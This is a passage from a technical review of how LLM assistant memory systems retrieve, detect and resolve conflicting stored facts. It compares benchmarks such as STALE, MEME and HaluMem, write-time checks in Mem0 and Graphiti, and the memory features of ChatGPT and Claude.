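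Chao and colleagues also traced two cross-attribute conflicts, and both sides of each would still have been retrieved with a smaller k. One user insulated their windows against coastal damp and later described sweeping red grit off stucco and checking the irrigation for agave plants. When this user asked what to prioritise around the house, the memory about damp ranked first and the desert evidence fourth, and the model recommended sealing the windows.

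The other user kept two nights a week free for friends, then started night shifts that left only one evening free. For a question about a regular commitment on Tuesdays and Thursdays, LightMem again ranked the old memory first and the new one fourth, but this time the model warned against the commitment. We can't estimate from three hand-picked cases how often a smaller k would have separated the two sides, but they show that the answer may depend on the wording as much as on the type of conflict.

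The test histories also made retrieval easier because the researchers removed unrelated chats that touched on the fact in question, to keep the right answer clear. In a real store, other memories about commuting could push the memory of the leg injury out of the top 20.

### Do models compare the two chats?

Chao and colleagues also examined *attention*, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes a later one. They gave Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B the whole history in context. For up to 20 scenarios in each group, they measured the average attention from the new chat to the old one, and from the question to both chats. Their baseline was attention to the neighbouring unrelated chats.

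Attention from the question to both relevant chats was well above the baseline. Attention from the new chat to the old one was much weaker and close to the baseline, so there was little sign that the models reconciled the two before they reached the question. Links were weaker for cross-attribute conflicts than for same-attribute ones. For everyday requests, correct answers tended to occur with relatively more attention to the new chat, especially in the models' middle layers.

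The data don't establish that the model keeps the two chats separate internally. It could compare them while processing the question, when it attends to both. The researchers describe their analysis as diagnostic, not causal, and the samples were small.

### MEME: facts that depend on other facts

Jung and colleagues built 100 episodes, half about a user's personal life and half about a software project. Nearly all the values are invented names, so a model can't answer from its training. Over several chats, the user states some facts, mentions which ones depend on others, and later changes one of them. Two of the six tasks test what follows from the change:

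- In *Cascade* questions, the user has given a rule for the new value. For example, the user says that their exercise routine will become yoga twice a week if their health condition changes. Once it changes, the right answer is yoga.
- In *Absence* questions, the user has said that one fact depends on another but not what would replace it. The right answer after the change is that the system doesn't know.

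Both are cross-attribute conflicts, but the user states the connection, which gives the system a useful clue. Users don't normally tell an assistant that marathon training depends on a healthy ankle, so a system that fails MEME would probably do no better with M1 and M3.

The study tested six systems, all with GPT-4.1-mini:

- BM25 keyword search
- embedding search with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small
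- Mem0
- Graphiti, which stores facts as dated links in a graph
- MD-flat, an agent that keeps notes in a single file
- Karpathy Wiki, an agent that compiles daily logs into articles

On average, the systems got 62% of the exact recall questions right, but only 3% of the Cascade questions and 1% of the Absence questions. No system exceeded 5% on either Cascade or Absence questions. To get credit, a system had to answer correctly both before and after the change, so a system that had never known the fact could not pass by answering "I don't know".

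Retrieval doesn't fully explain this. With the whole 35,000-token transcript in its context, GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 3% on Cascade and 4% on Absence. Given only the relevant facts, it scored 74% and 37%. The model applied rules far more reliably when it didn't have to find the rule and the change in the chat itself.

#### One question traced through six systems

In one software-project episode, the correct answer to a Cascade question was James Lee, but all six systems answered Hyunwoo Nam, which had been correct before the change. Jung and colleagues traced the relevant facts through storage, retention and retrieval. Every system had the rule and the old value, so the cause of the error depended on what happened to the change.

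| System | What happened to the change | Did the answering model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | It ranked below the top five chunks | No |
| Graphiti | The graph stored it, but it ranked below the top ten | No |
| Karpathy Wiki | It stayed in the daily log, and the agent answered from an article with the old value | No |
| MD-flat | The retrieval step read the notes file but left it out | No |
| text-embedding-3-small | The search retrieved it | Yes |
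| Mem0 | The search retrieved it | Yes |

Four of the six systems did not pass the change to the answering model, as the separation hypothesis predicts. The other two supplied everything the model needed, but it still gave the old answer. Both of those systems search by embedding similarity, which the geometry suggests should work worst for cross-attribute conflicts. But the embedding search returned five chunks of up to 4,096 tokens each, so a chunk could contain the change along with plenty of other text.

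A follow-up experiment on 20 episodes gives a better idea of how common each kind of failure was. For every system except Karpathy Wiki, the researchers kept the retrieved text and replaced only the answering model's instructions. They told the model to find any dependency rules, check whether the source had changed, and then answer.

| System | Cascade, before → after | Absence, before → after |
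|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 3% → 34% | 0% → 41% |
| Mem0 | 0% → 12% | 0% → 37% |
| BM25 | 0% → 16% | 0% → 11% |
| Graphiti | 3% → 9% | 0% → 11% |
| MD-flat | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The text was the same both times, so embedding search must already have retrieved enough to answer about a third of the Cascade questions. MD-flat did not improve, which fits the trace. The prompt is a flawed remedy because it contains instructions for solving exactly what the benchmark tests, and because it lowered exact recall for embedding search from 95% to 55%.

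#### Raising k from 5 to 40

A larger k should help if the change ranked just below the cut-off. The researchers tried k = 5, 10, 20 and 40 on 40 episodes, with Claude Sonnet 4 writing the answers. Cascade accuracy stayed between 0% and 2% for BM25, embedding search and Mem0. Absence accuracy rose from 8% to 25% for BM25 and from 15% to 23% for embedding search at k = 20, then fell at k = 40. Mem0's absence accuracy never exceeded 4%.

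For BM25 and embedding search, they then took the questions that a system had answered correctly before the change but wrongly afterwards, and checked what the context contained.

| | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade failures examined | 57 | 34 | 22 | 22 |
| Rule and change both in context | 44% | 71% | 45% | 45% |
| Absence failures examined | 58 | 16 | 7 | 12 |
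| Rule and change both in context | 41% | 56% | 86% | 83% |

With k = 20 and k = 40 combined, the model had both the rule and the change in context for 45% of the Cascade failures and 84% of the Absence failures. In the rest, retrieval found the rule but missed the change, just as LightMem tended to miss the update.

These percentages cover only failures, and the samples are small at the higher values of k. The 84% comes from 16 of 19 cases. The Cascade result is also odd. An episode averages only 20 to 23 chats, and most chats fit into one chunk each, so k = 40 should return the whole transcript. It is hard to see how retrieval could still miss the change in 12 of the 22 failures. I would put more weight on the k = 5 results, where retrieval missed the change in slightly over half of the failures of each kind.

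#### Updating the dependent facts in advance

The largest improvement came from changing the model that writes the memories. Jung and colleagues gave MD-flat's notes file to Claude Opus 4.7 and tested it on 20 episodes. Cascade accuracy rose from 0% to 32%, and Absence accuracy from 7% to 59%.

Opus wrote each dependency as a separate note, such as "if health condition changes, exercise routine becomes yoga 2x/week". When the user later reported that their tendinitis had cleared up, Opus looked for notes that depended on it and recorded that the routine was now yoga. In another episode, a software team moved to a different hosting platform without saying how this affected their other settings. Opus deleted the settings that depended on the old platform and left a note to ask the user about them.

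This removes the need for co-retrieval. Opus has already combined the rule and the change, so the system only has to retrieve one up-to-date statement to answer the later question about exercise. The same model barely helped Mem0 or Graphiti, whose extraction steps strip out the wording about dependencies.

It cost about $4.54 per episode instead of $0.065, roughly 70 times as much. Opus also paraphrased and reorganised the notes, which cut exact recall from 95% to 60% and the ability to list a fact's past values from 70% to 20%. Three further runs scored 38% on Cascade and 40% on Absence with Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the answers, and 20% and 25% with the cheaper GLM-5.1.

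### A later run with a stronger model

GPT-4.1-mini answers so few dependency questions correctly that it is hard to tell how much retrieval matters. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran MEME in October with newer memory systems and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| What DeepSeek-V4-Flash could read | Cascade | Absence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant evidence, in date order | 82% | 92% |
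| The whole transcript | 48% | 24% |
| Text retrieved by the best memory system for each task | 9% | 20% |

With this model, retrieval looks like a much bigger problem for Cascade questions. The model answers most of them correctly when given the right evidence and nearly half when given the entire transcript, but almost none after a retrieval step.

Bao and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the retrieved text contained the answer and everything needed to derive it. For a Cascade question, that means the rule and the change that triggers it. Their own system, RAW-RAG, retrieves 15 passages of up to 256 tokens from the original chats. It retrieved the complete evidence for 56% of questions, more than any of the six other systems compared. Mem0 did so for 39%.

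Those figures combine 164 Cascade questions with 100 questions about the history of a single fact, but we can estimate the Cascade rate for RAW-RAG:

1. It had complete evidence for 149 of the 264 questions.
2. At most 100 of these were history questions, which leaves at least 49 Cascade questions, or 30%.
3. DeepSeek answered 87 history questions correctly from RAW-RAG's passages. If it had complete evidence for all of these, at most 62 of the 149 were Cascade questions, or 38%.

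So RAW-RAG probably retrieved both the rule and the change for about a third of the Cascade questions. This estimate assumes that the judge was right and that DeepSeek didn't guess any histories, but it is the closest these studies come to a co-retrieval rate for cross-attribute conflicts alone.

Retrieval was not the only problem. DeepSeek answered only six Cascade questions correctly from RAW-RAG's passages, so it must have failed at least 43 for which the passages contained all the evidence. The passages for the remaining failures, around two thirds or more of the total, lacked at least some of the evidence.

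### Counts for same-attribute conflicts

Other studies have found much higher rates of co-retrieval for same-attribute conflicts. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 468 public facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The store held all 995 versions of these facts, and each query asked for the current one. Cosine similarity put both a current and an outdated version in the top five results for 97.4% of queries. Keyword search did so for 99.1%, and adding a recency term to cosine similarity lowered its rate only to 93.6%.

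The queries and stored statements all named the person or organisation in full, which makes the search easy. In a smaller sample of 150, where later statements used a short form such as a surname, cosine similarity still retrieved both versions for 92.7% of queries.

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) found the same with keyword search over 455 synthetic facts. The search retrieved both versions of the fact for all 74 questions that had a conflict, even when there was room for only about four statements.

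These rates are for stores that keep every fact. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) compared this kind of store with one where a new fact replaces any older fact under the same key. Without replacement, 70.3% of prompts contained an outdated value, usually alongside the current one. Replacement reduced this to none of 1,200 prompts. In Murshed's smaller sample, the top five results contained both versions of a fact for 94.7% of queries with one release of Mem0 and 59.3% with another. Graphiti had marked most of the outdated facts as invalid but still returned them, at a rate of 94.7%. Ranking valid facts first cut that rate to 12.0%.

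Retrieval sometimes returns only one of two memories that conflict about the same attribute. *MemTrace* (2026) describes a user whose count of bird species had risen from 27 to 32. The store contained both numbers, but the search returned only the old one. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, found that memory systems often keep facts on the right topic but lose the context, date or source needed to see how they conflict. Many benchmarks don't count such cases. Tao and colleagues, for example, check whether the correct memory is in the top three results, but not whether the conflicting one is there too.

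### How the two types compare

| Study and method | Conflicts | Text retrieved | Both sides in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poikarayil and colleagues, keyword search | Same-attribute | About 4 statements | 100% |
| Murshed, cosine similarity | Same-attribute | 5 statements | 97% |
| Chao and colleagues, direct questions | Both types | 20 memories | 71% |
| Chao and colleagues, everyday requests | Both types | 20 memories | 52% |
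| Bao and colleagues, RAW-RAG | Cross-attribute | 15 passages | About 30% to 38% (estimated) |

The rows are in the order we would expect from embedding geometry, but the studies differ in so many ways that the gaps between rows mean little. For same-attribute conflicts between short, similarly worded facts, the separation hypothesis is wrong unless something removes one side first. M1 and M2 are worded less alike than the facts in the top two rows, so they would probably be retrieved together less often.

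For cross-attribute conflicts, the hypothesis is partly right. Separation seems to be common, perhaps more common than co-retrieval, but co-retrieval still happens about a third of the time, which is too often to call rare. The wording of the query also matters a great deal. A direct question about an old fact guides the search towards at least one side of the conflict. The scheduled task "write this week's long-run plan" is more like STALE's everyday requests, for which LightMem missed the new evidence about a third of the time.

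Neither benchmark repeats the same question week after week, so these results don't show whether LightMem would retrieve an injury one Sunday after missing it the Sunday before.

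## Checking new memories against old ones when they are stored

A memory system can deal with a conflict when it saves the newer statement, before any user query. In a *write-time check*, the software compares a new memory with some of the stored ones and may then edit, delete or mark the old ones. Both statements are in one context during the check, so the system can address the conflict then. If the check works, the conflict is resolved before retrieval can separate the two statements.

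These checks can remove most same-attribute conflicts when a capable model makes the decision. They are less reliable for cross-attribute conflicts, because most systems use embedding similarity to choose which memories to compare, just as they use it to retrieve memories for queries.

### Add, update, delete or ignore

The system that Chhikara and colleagues described in 2025 saves a memory in four steps:

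1. A language model extracts candidate facts from the latest messages.
2. For each candidate, the software finds the ten stored memories with the most similar embeddings.
3. A model (GPT-4o-mini in their experiments) reads the candidate beside those ten and picks one of four operations.
4. The software carries out the operation.

| Operation | When the model should pick it | Example |
|---|---|---|
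| ADD | No stored memory is equivalent | The user mentions a sprained ankle for the first time |
| UPDATE | The candidate adds detail to a stored memory | The October marathon is in Amsterdam |
| DELETE | The candidate contradicts a stored memory | The user has given up running, so M1 goes |
| NOOP | The store needs no change | The user mentions the marathon again |

Murshed tried this on two statements, first that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and then that he rides for TotalEnergies. An older release of Mem0, which still checked new memories against old ones, ended up with one memory that named the current team.

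The method worked less well on a larger set of 329 statements about 150 changing facts. With a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B, making the decisions, the system made 269 additions, 149 updates and 31 deletions, leaving 238 memories. For 84 of the 150 test queries, the search returned a memory marked as updated that still gave the old value.

A stronger model largely fixed this. When Murshed gave both models the same extraction instructions, the top five results contained both an old and a current value for 65.3% of queries with Qwen2.5-14B, but for only 2.7% with GLM-4.6. This suggests that the design can remove same-attribute conflicts if the model is good enough. However, the test used short, explicit statements about named people and organisations, and a chatty user's messages would be harder to handle.

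### Marking a relation as no longer valid

Zep's engine, Graphiti, keeps the old statement and records when it stopped being true. It stores facts as relations in a graph, so M1 might become a link from "user" to "October marathon" labelled "is training for". Zep's *Mem0 Migration* lists up to four dates for each relation: when the system created it, when the fact became valid, when something invalidated it, and when it expired. The graph can therefore represent a user who mentions in June that they stopped running in May.

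When a new statement arrives, the software proceeds as follows:

1. A model extracts the people, things and relations in it.
2. The software looks for existing relations that might conflict with the new one. According to Neo4j's *Graphiti*, published by a graph database company, it uses embedding, keyword and graph search for this.
3. A model judges whether the new relation contradicts any of those it found.
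4. If so, ordinary code sets the end date of the old relation to the start date of the new one.

MemoryPlugin's *Updates and Conflicts*, a guide by a company that sells a memory tool, adds that the code closes a relation only if it is still open and began before the new one, so the model never has to do arithmetic with dates. When M2 arrives in June, the code marks M1 as true from March to June, and the system can still answer questions about what the user was doing in April.

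In Murshed's test, Graphiti invalidated 157 relations for 179 changes of fact. It used the same small model as before and made about four model calls per statement. With GLM-4.6 it invalidated 162, so the choice of model mattered much less than it did for Mem0.

Graphiti's default search then returned the invalidated relations along with the valid ones. Using those results, Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly 59.3% of the time. Ranking the valid relations first raised this to 89.3% without changing the store, so a write-time check is of little use if its results don't affect retrieval.

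### Which old memories get compared

In both designs, the model sees only the old memories that a search returns. At this stage the new memory is the query, so an old memory's cosine similarity to the query is the similarity between the two memories, ρ in the earlier formula.

This helps the system catch same-attribute conflicts. In Yadav's measurements, contradictions were much closer to the original fact than other new facts were. M1 should therefore be among the ten memories the model compares with M2.

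M3's conflict with M1 is harder to catch. The ten memories closest to "The user has a badly sprained ankle" may well be about an old knee injury, a physiotherapist and a painkiller that upsets the user's stomach. If M1 ranks fifteenth, the model adds M3 without seeing M1, and both stay in the store. The system misses the conflict for the same reason a query about the ankle would miss the marathon. Graph search helps only if something already links the two memories, and a link through "user" doesn't narrow the search much because it leads to most of a personal store.

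A conflict missed at this stage can also persist. The system compares new memories with old ones but does not compare old ones with each other, so it has only one chance to compare M1 and M3, in June. After that, resolving the conflict depends on a later statement that happens to resemble both, or on a background process that rewrites the store, which some commercial assistants have.

#### LightMem on the STALE conflicts

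Chao and colleagues measured both parts of this process for LightMem, the strongest existing memory system in their STALE tests. When the new evidence arrived, LightMem retrieved three related entries, which included the old evidence in 60.5% of cases. The model marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

For 400 conflicts, this works out as follows:

| | Conflicts |
|---|---|
| New evidence arrives | 400 |
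| Old evidence among the three recalled entries | 242 |
| Old entry judged to need an update | 8 |

LightMem caught about 2% of the conflicts when it stored the new evidence. The search missed the old memory in 158 cases and found it in 242, but the model failed to recognise the conflict in 234 of those. These figures combine 200 same-attribute and 200 cross-attribute conflicts. Even if the search found the old memory for every same-attribute conflict, it must also have found it for at least 42 (21%) of the cross-attribute ones, although it could return only three memories.

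In most of these failures, the old and new statements were together in one context and the model left the old one unchanged, so these failures don't support the separation hypothesis. The conflicts in STALE are implicit, which makes them easy to overlook, and the model was GPT-4o-mini.

Murshed found a similar pattern with explicit statements. For each new statement, GLM-4.6 read the four most similar stored ones and decided which, if any, described the same fact. The right one was among the four 97.0% of the time when statements used full names, and 86.1% when later ones used short forms such as a surname. Yet the model left 27.6% of facts split across more than one entry with full names and 52.4% with short forms, mostly because it did not merge statements that belonged together. This test used only that one question, without the rest of Mem0's system, which may be why the same model did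 so much better in Mem0.

### HaluMem's results on updating

In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested the stages of a memory system separately instead of grading only its final answers. They wrote long chat histories for invented users, covering 10 to 20 years of each user's life, and listed about 15,000 memories that a system should extract. They also listed the pairs of old and new memories that should result from each update, such as a user's health going from "Good" to "Poor". They checked the system after every session.

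In *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) reprint the scores beside those of their own system, MOSAIC. The longer of HaluMem's two versions adds more chat for each user.

| System | Correct updates, Medium | Correct updates, Long | Facts extracted, Medium | Facts extracted, Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 62.1% | 65.3% | 74.1% | 81.9% |
| MOSAIC | 55.8% | 83.3% | 83.9% | 90.7% |
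| Zep | 47.3% | 37.4% | Not given | Not given |
| Mem0 | 25.5% | 1.5% | 42.9% | 3.2% |
| Supermemory | 16.4% | 17.0% | 41.5% | 53.0% |
| Memobase | 5.2% | 4.1% | 14.6% | 6.2% |

Nearly all the failures were omissions. Every system except MOSAIC made wrong updates at most about 1% of the time. MOSAIC made them about 3% to 4% of the time, but it ran on a newer model, so its scores can't be fairly compared with the others.

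When a system omits an update, it may have saved the new fact and left the old one beside it, which creates a conflict, or it may never have extracted the new fact, which leaves an outdated memory with nothing to contradict it. Mem0 made only 1.5% of the updates on the long version, probably because it extracted only 3.2% of the facts there. Supermemory extracted 53.0% of the facts but made only 17.0% of the updates, so it probably left many old facts next to their replacements. HaluMem shows that write-time updating was unreliable in commercial systems in 2025, but it doesn't show how many contradictions each store ended up with.

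### Searching beyond the most similar memories

If similarity won't connect an ankle to a marathon, a system can ask a language model what an injury is likely to affect. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that does this. It files memories under a fixed list of areas of a user's life, each divided into narrower slots. When a chat suggests that something has changed, CUPMem gathers old memories from three places:

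- the slots that the change concerns directly
- other areas that a model expects the change to affect
- the most similar memories in the whole store

A model then decides whether to keep each of these memories, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark it as unknown because nothing reliable has taken its place. When the user later asks a question, the answering model can rely only on memories that are still active, and the system blocks assumptions that the check has ruled out.

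In the runner example, M3 directly concerns the user's health. A health problem is likely to affect exercise, so CUPMem would also examine M1, even if the two embeddings are very different. "Unknown" would be a sensible verdict on M1, since the ankle may have healed by October. M4 is a promise by the assistant, so CUPMem would check it only if the list of areas includes one for promises.

CUPMem scored 68.0% on STALE, against 8.7% for the same model, GPT-4o-mini, reading the chat history directly. LightMem, also with GPT-4o-mini, scored 17.8%, which is the better comparison between memory systems. The most striking result is that cross-attribute conflicts were hardly more difficult for CUPMem than same-attribute ones:

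| Question | Same-attribute | Cross-attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 91% | 89% |
| False premise | 78% | 75% |
| Everyday request | 32% | 43% |

The same small model that updated almost nothing in LightMem could therefore spot most of these conflicts when the software told it to look for them. The everyday requests remained hard, presumably because the model still had to apply the new fact to a task without the user prompting it to do so. Chao and colleagues built both the benchmark and the prototype, although they fixed CUPMem's list of areas before the evaluation and did not derive it from the topics used to generate the test. They also changed the search, the judgement and the answering method together, so the total gain doesn't show how much the wider search contributed.

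#### MOSAIC's graph neighbours

MOSAIC also stores memories in a graph and compares each new one with its neighbours, but it still mostly depends on similarity search. Zhao and colleagues link two memories if they come up in the same conversation or if their similarity is above 0.4, and the conflict check uses the nearest neighbours by embedding similarity. A model then looks for numerical, semantic and logical contradictions. The system can update the old memory, reject the new one, or flag both for a person to review.

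To test this, they planted 50 errors in guidelines for treating high blood pressure, such as a target of below 160/100 instead of below 130/80. MOSAIC caught 33. The best of six other memory systems caught 7, and Mem0 caught 2. However, these systems used GPT-4o, while MOSAIC used a newer Qwen model. The score also counts only errors caught, so a system that flagged every statement would get a perfect score.

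About ten of MOSAIC's 17 misses were logical contradictions between memories too dissimilar for its similarity search to connect. In most of the others, the wrong number was plausible enough to go undetected. The search missed those ten even though all the statements came from one set of medical guidelines. A personal store covers far more subjects, so similarity search would probably miss a larger share of its conflicts.

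### The cost of checking everything

A store of n memories contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 2,000 memories, a full check has to cover

2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 pairs

A system that compares each new memory with ten old ones makes about 20,000 comparisons over the same period, or 1% of the pairs. Most of the skipped pairs, such as a shoe size and a dentist's name, don't need to be compared, but M1 and M3 could easily be skipped too.

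Each time a new memory arrives, a model could read the whole store in one call instead of checking each pair of memories separately. At 20 tokens per memory, the full store is only 40,000 tokens. Over the life of the store, the model would read about 40 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million, that would cost $40, or two cents per memory, compared with roughly 40 cents in total for reading ten old memories each time. Two cents per memory is a reasonable price to avoid sending an injured person on a two-hour run, but a company with a million such users would pay $40 million.

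A model can also read everything and still miss how a change affects other facts. In the MEME benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini had a whole 35,000-token transcript in its context and missed nearly all the consequences of a change. Claude Opus 4.7 did much better by looking up dependent facts as it saved each change.

#### Conflicts among three or more statements

Checking all 1,999,000 pairs would still miss some conflicts that only appear when three memories are combined, such as the earlier one between a £500 limit for a trip, a decision to fly and flights that cost £600. A store of 2,000 memories contains about 1.3 billion sets of three, far too many to check one by one.

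Some systems exclude such cases by definition. *TOKI* (2026), which proposes formal rules for resolving contradictions in agents' memories, defines a contradiction as two facts that hold at the same time and have the same subject and relation but different values. Two current home cities fit this definition, but the trip doesn't. M1 and M3 don't fit either, because being injured and training for a race are different relations.

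An older approach is to give the whole set to a solver. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, stored a question-answering model's own yes-or-no answers about animals and plants, together with rules that connect them. Each answer had a weight that reflected the model's confidence, and each rule had a weight too. A program called a weighted MaxSAT solver then looked for the set of answers with the lowest total cost, where

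cost = weights of the answers it reverses + weights of the rules it leaves broken

Suppose the model says that a swallow is a bird (weight 0.9) and that a swallow has gills (weight 0.6), and a rule with weight 1 says that birds don't have gills. The solver has three simple options:

| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Keep both answers and break the rule | 1.0 |
| Reverse "a swallow is a bird" | 0.9 |
| Reverse "a swallow has gills" | 0.6 |

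It picks the last one. The system also included relevant stored answers in later questions, for example by adding that a swallow is not a fish. Together, these two methods made the system's answers more accurate and more consistent.

Unlike similarity search, *BeliefBank* uses a solver that considers all the stored answers at once, and a rule can involve any number of them. A rule that the cost of travel must not exceed the budget would detect the conflict in the trip example. Solvers also avoid Cherniak's problem of writing out an entire truth table. They can often handle thousands of statements, although the worst cases remain very slow.

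The rules are hard to get. The researchers prepared theirs in advance for a narrow subject, and nobody has a complete list of rules about ankles, marathons, budgets and everything else in a user's life. A language model could write rules as memories arrive, but it would have to come up with the rule that connects two memories, which is much the same problem as noticing that they conflict.

### Mem0 now only adds memories

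Mem0 no longer has a model decide whether to update or delete memories. According to Mem0's *Open Source*, a migration guide for developers, the new version extracts facts in a single model call and only adds them. It still fetches the ten most related memories before extraction, but as context for avoiding duplicates. After extraction, the software discards any new memory whose text is identical to a stored one, which it detects by comparing MD5 hashes (short fingerprints of the text). "The user lives in Seattle" and "The user is living in Seattle" have different hashes, so both would pass this test.

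Mem0's *Platform* describes the same change for the company's hosted service, where "nothing is overwritten or deleted" during extraction. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store keeps both locations. Developers can still delete memories with a separate command or give them an expiry date.

Mem0's reasons are that the model can concentrate on understanding the conversation, extraction takes about one second instead of two, and the store keeps pairs of memories that only look contradictory, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. Its score on the LongMemEval benchmark rose from 67.8 to 93.4.

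That rise doesn't show that the old check was harmful, because Mem0 also introduced hybrid search and began storing the assistant's statements. The score on the 56 questions about those statements rose by more than 50 points, which accounts for about 6 points of the overall 25.6-point rise.

The change matters most for same-attribute conflicts. M1 and M2 now both survive, so P(S) is close to 1 for any two statements the system extracts. Search usually retrieves both sides of such a conflict, so the model has to deal with the contradiction while answering the user. The change makes little difference for M1 and M3, since the old version would probably never have compared them.

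Mem0's ranking is meant to put current information first. In the test with Peter Sagan's teams, Murshed found that version 2.0.11 stored both statements and ranked the outdated one first. On the larger set, the new version turned 329 statements into 857 memories and ranked a current value first for 48.0% of queries, compared with 57.3% for the old version. Qwen2.5-14B then answered 62.7% of questions correctly from the new version's results and 72.0% from the old version's. When the statements used short forms of names, the new version did better, with 58.0% correct compared with 50.0% for the old version. The old check therefore helped only modestly when a small model made the decisions.

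### When keeping everything is worse than having no memory

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studies a more extreme case, in which the right answer reverses and the old memories become misleading. A simulated agent had to choose a tool for each task. After it learned which tool worked, the accepted tool changed without warning. The simulation ran 160 tasks with each of 50 random seeds.

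| Method | Success after a full reversal |
|---|---|
| Append-only memory | 21.0% |
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Memory that revokes contradicted entries | 95.0% |

Append-only memory did well while conditions were stable, so the result applies only to reversals. Results were almost the same when the agent ran real tools on real files.

TEPA, the method in the last row, files each memory under a key, such as a type of task, and counts later evidence for and against that memory. When recent evidence mostly contradicts a memory, TEPA moves it to an archive that ordinary retrieval doesn't search. Most of TEPA's remaining errors came in the first few tasks after a reversal, before enough evidence had built up.

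If retrieval returns an outdated memory with probability ξ and the agent then follows it with probability η, the memory causes an error with probability ξη. Storing memories is worse than having no memories when ξη exceeds b, the benefit from memories that are still correct. For example, if an outdated memory is retrieved 80% of the time and the agent follows it half the time, the other memories would have to raise the success rate by more than 40 percentage points for the store to help.

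The agents in these simulations were scripts, not language models, so the experiment gives little evidence of what η would be for a real assistant. Zhou and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 300 questions about facts that had been updated. It scored 58.3% with append-only memory and 89.0% when newer facts replaced older ones, both with TEPA and with a simple rule that kept the latest value.

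In another simulation, about user preferences, append-only memory succeeded 13.8% of the time after a reversal, compared with 83.7% for no memory. A version of TEPA that also tested new memories before using them reached 87.2%, but over the whole run it did no better than no memory. Because TEPA detects conflicts only between memories with the same key, it would not connect M1 with M3.

#### Deleting too much

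Overwriting also has drawbacks. *PACMI* (2026) compares several ways of invalidating memories, including one in which a language model rewrites old memories in place. That method found every memory that had directly gone out of date but answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because it had erased the earlier values.

A weak model can also delete the wrong facts. Murshed tested a method called ERASE, in which a model reviews the five stored facts nearest to each new statement and keeps, rewrites or deletes each one. ERASE worked very well with GLM-4.6 when statements used full names. With Qwen2.5-14B, it deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention, and for 13.3% of the test facts, the search results contained neither the old nor the new version.

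*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) recommends overwriting for facts that people revise, such as addresses, settings and schedules. This is sensible for an address, because the new one completely replaces the old one, which is rarely needed again. A sprained ankle is different because it heals. If the system deletes M1 in June, the assistant can't resume the marathon plan when the user is fit again in August. If the system marks M1 as inactive or unknown instead, it can keep M1 out of the Sunday plans for now and ask about the race later.

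## What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini load into context

The separation hypothesis assumes that an assistant searches its memories and reads only the closest matches. Commercial assistants often don't work this way. ChatGPT's 2025 memory and Claude's older one both add a prepared summary of the user to new chats, whatever the user asks. If the summary mentions both the marathon and the ankle, the model reads about both even when the question is about hotels.

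Conflicting memories can still stay apart if the process that writes the summary leaves one of them out. Some products also keep each project's memories out of other projects.

The companies' help pages and announcements leave out most of the technical detail about these features, so the table entries marked with an asterisk rely on outsiders who questioned the products or read their code.

| Product | Loaded automatically | Found on demand | Rewritten in the background | Kept apart |
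|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Custom instructions; a summary of past chats (2025 version)* | Past chats, files, connected apps | The summary | Projects with project-only memory |
| Claude, current memory | Anthropic doesn't specify | Past chats (paid plans) | Nothing described; Claude updates memory during chats | One project's memory from another's |
| Claude, older memory | A summary of past chats | Past chats (paid plans) | The summary, every 24 hours | Each project from everything else |
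| Claude Code | Project instructions; an index of memory files* | Other memory files*; instructions for subfolders | Memory files, by a feature not yet switched on* | Instructions for subfolders it hasn't read |

Google's Gemini has a comparable feature, called personal context. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das et al., 2026) groups Gemini with ChatGPT and Claude as assistants that retain details across sessions, some at the user's request and some automatically. This description doesn't establish whether Gemini loads a summary, searches past chats or does both, so we can't infer how often its context would include both the marathon and the ankle.

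### ChatGPT's list of saved memories

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of ChatGPT's current memory system, describes three stages. In the first, which began in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote short notes during a chat, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". One example in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* is a kindergarten teacher who has 25 students and prefers 50-minute lessons.

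Outside investigators reported that ChatGPT inserted saved memories into the context as a list. This fits OpenAI's advice in *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* to use saved memories for "anything you want it to always keep in mind".

When a system loads the whole list of memories, k equals the number of memories, so similarity doesn't affect which ones enter the context. In Elga and Rayo's terms, every row of the access table contains the same information. The context includes all four running memories whether the user types "Write this week's long-run plan" or asks about hotels in Lisbon. P(R given S) is 1, including for conflicts among three or more memories, such as the trip budget that doesn't cover the flights.

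OpenAI has acknowledged that such lists contained contradictions. In an FAQ from June 2026, which the technology news site Thurrott quotes, the company wrote that saved memories "could also contradict one another". Its example was "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle", the same cross-attribute conflict as M1 and M3. According to the FAQ, such contradictions made personalization less accurate. (The sentence does not appear in the company's current help page, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.)

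This admission is some evidence against the separation hypothesis. If the software inserted the full list, the model had both statements in its context whenever it made one of these mistakes, and it failed to detect the conflict or to act on it. But OpenAI gave no figures for how often memories contradicted one another or what went wrong when they did.

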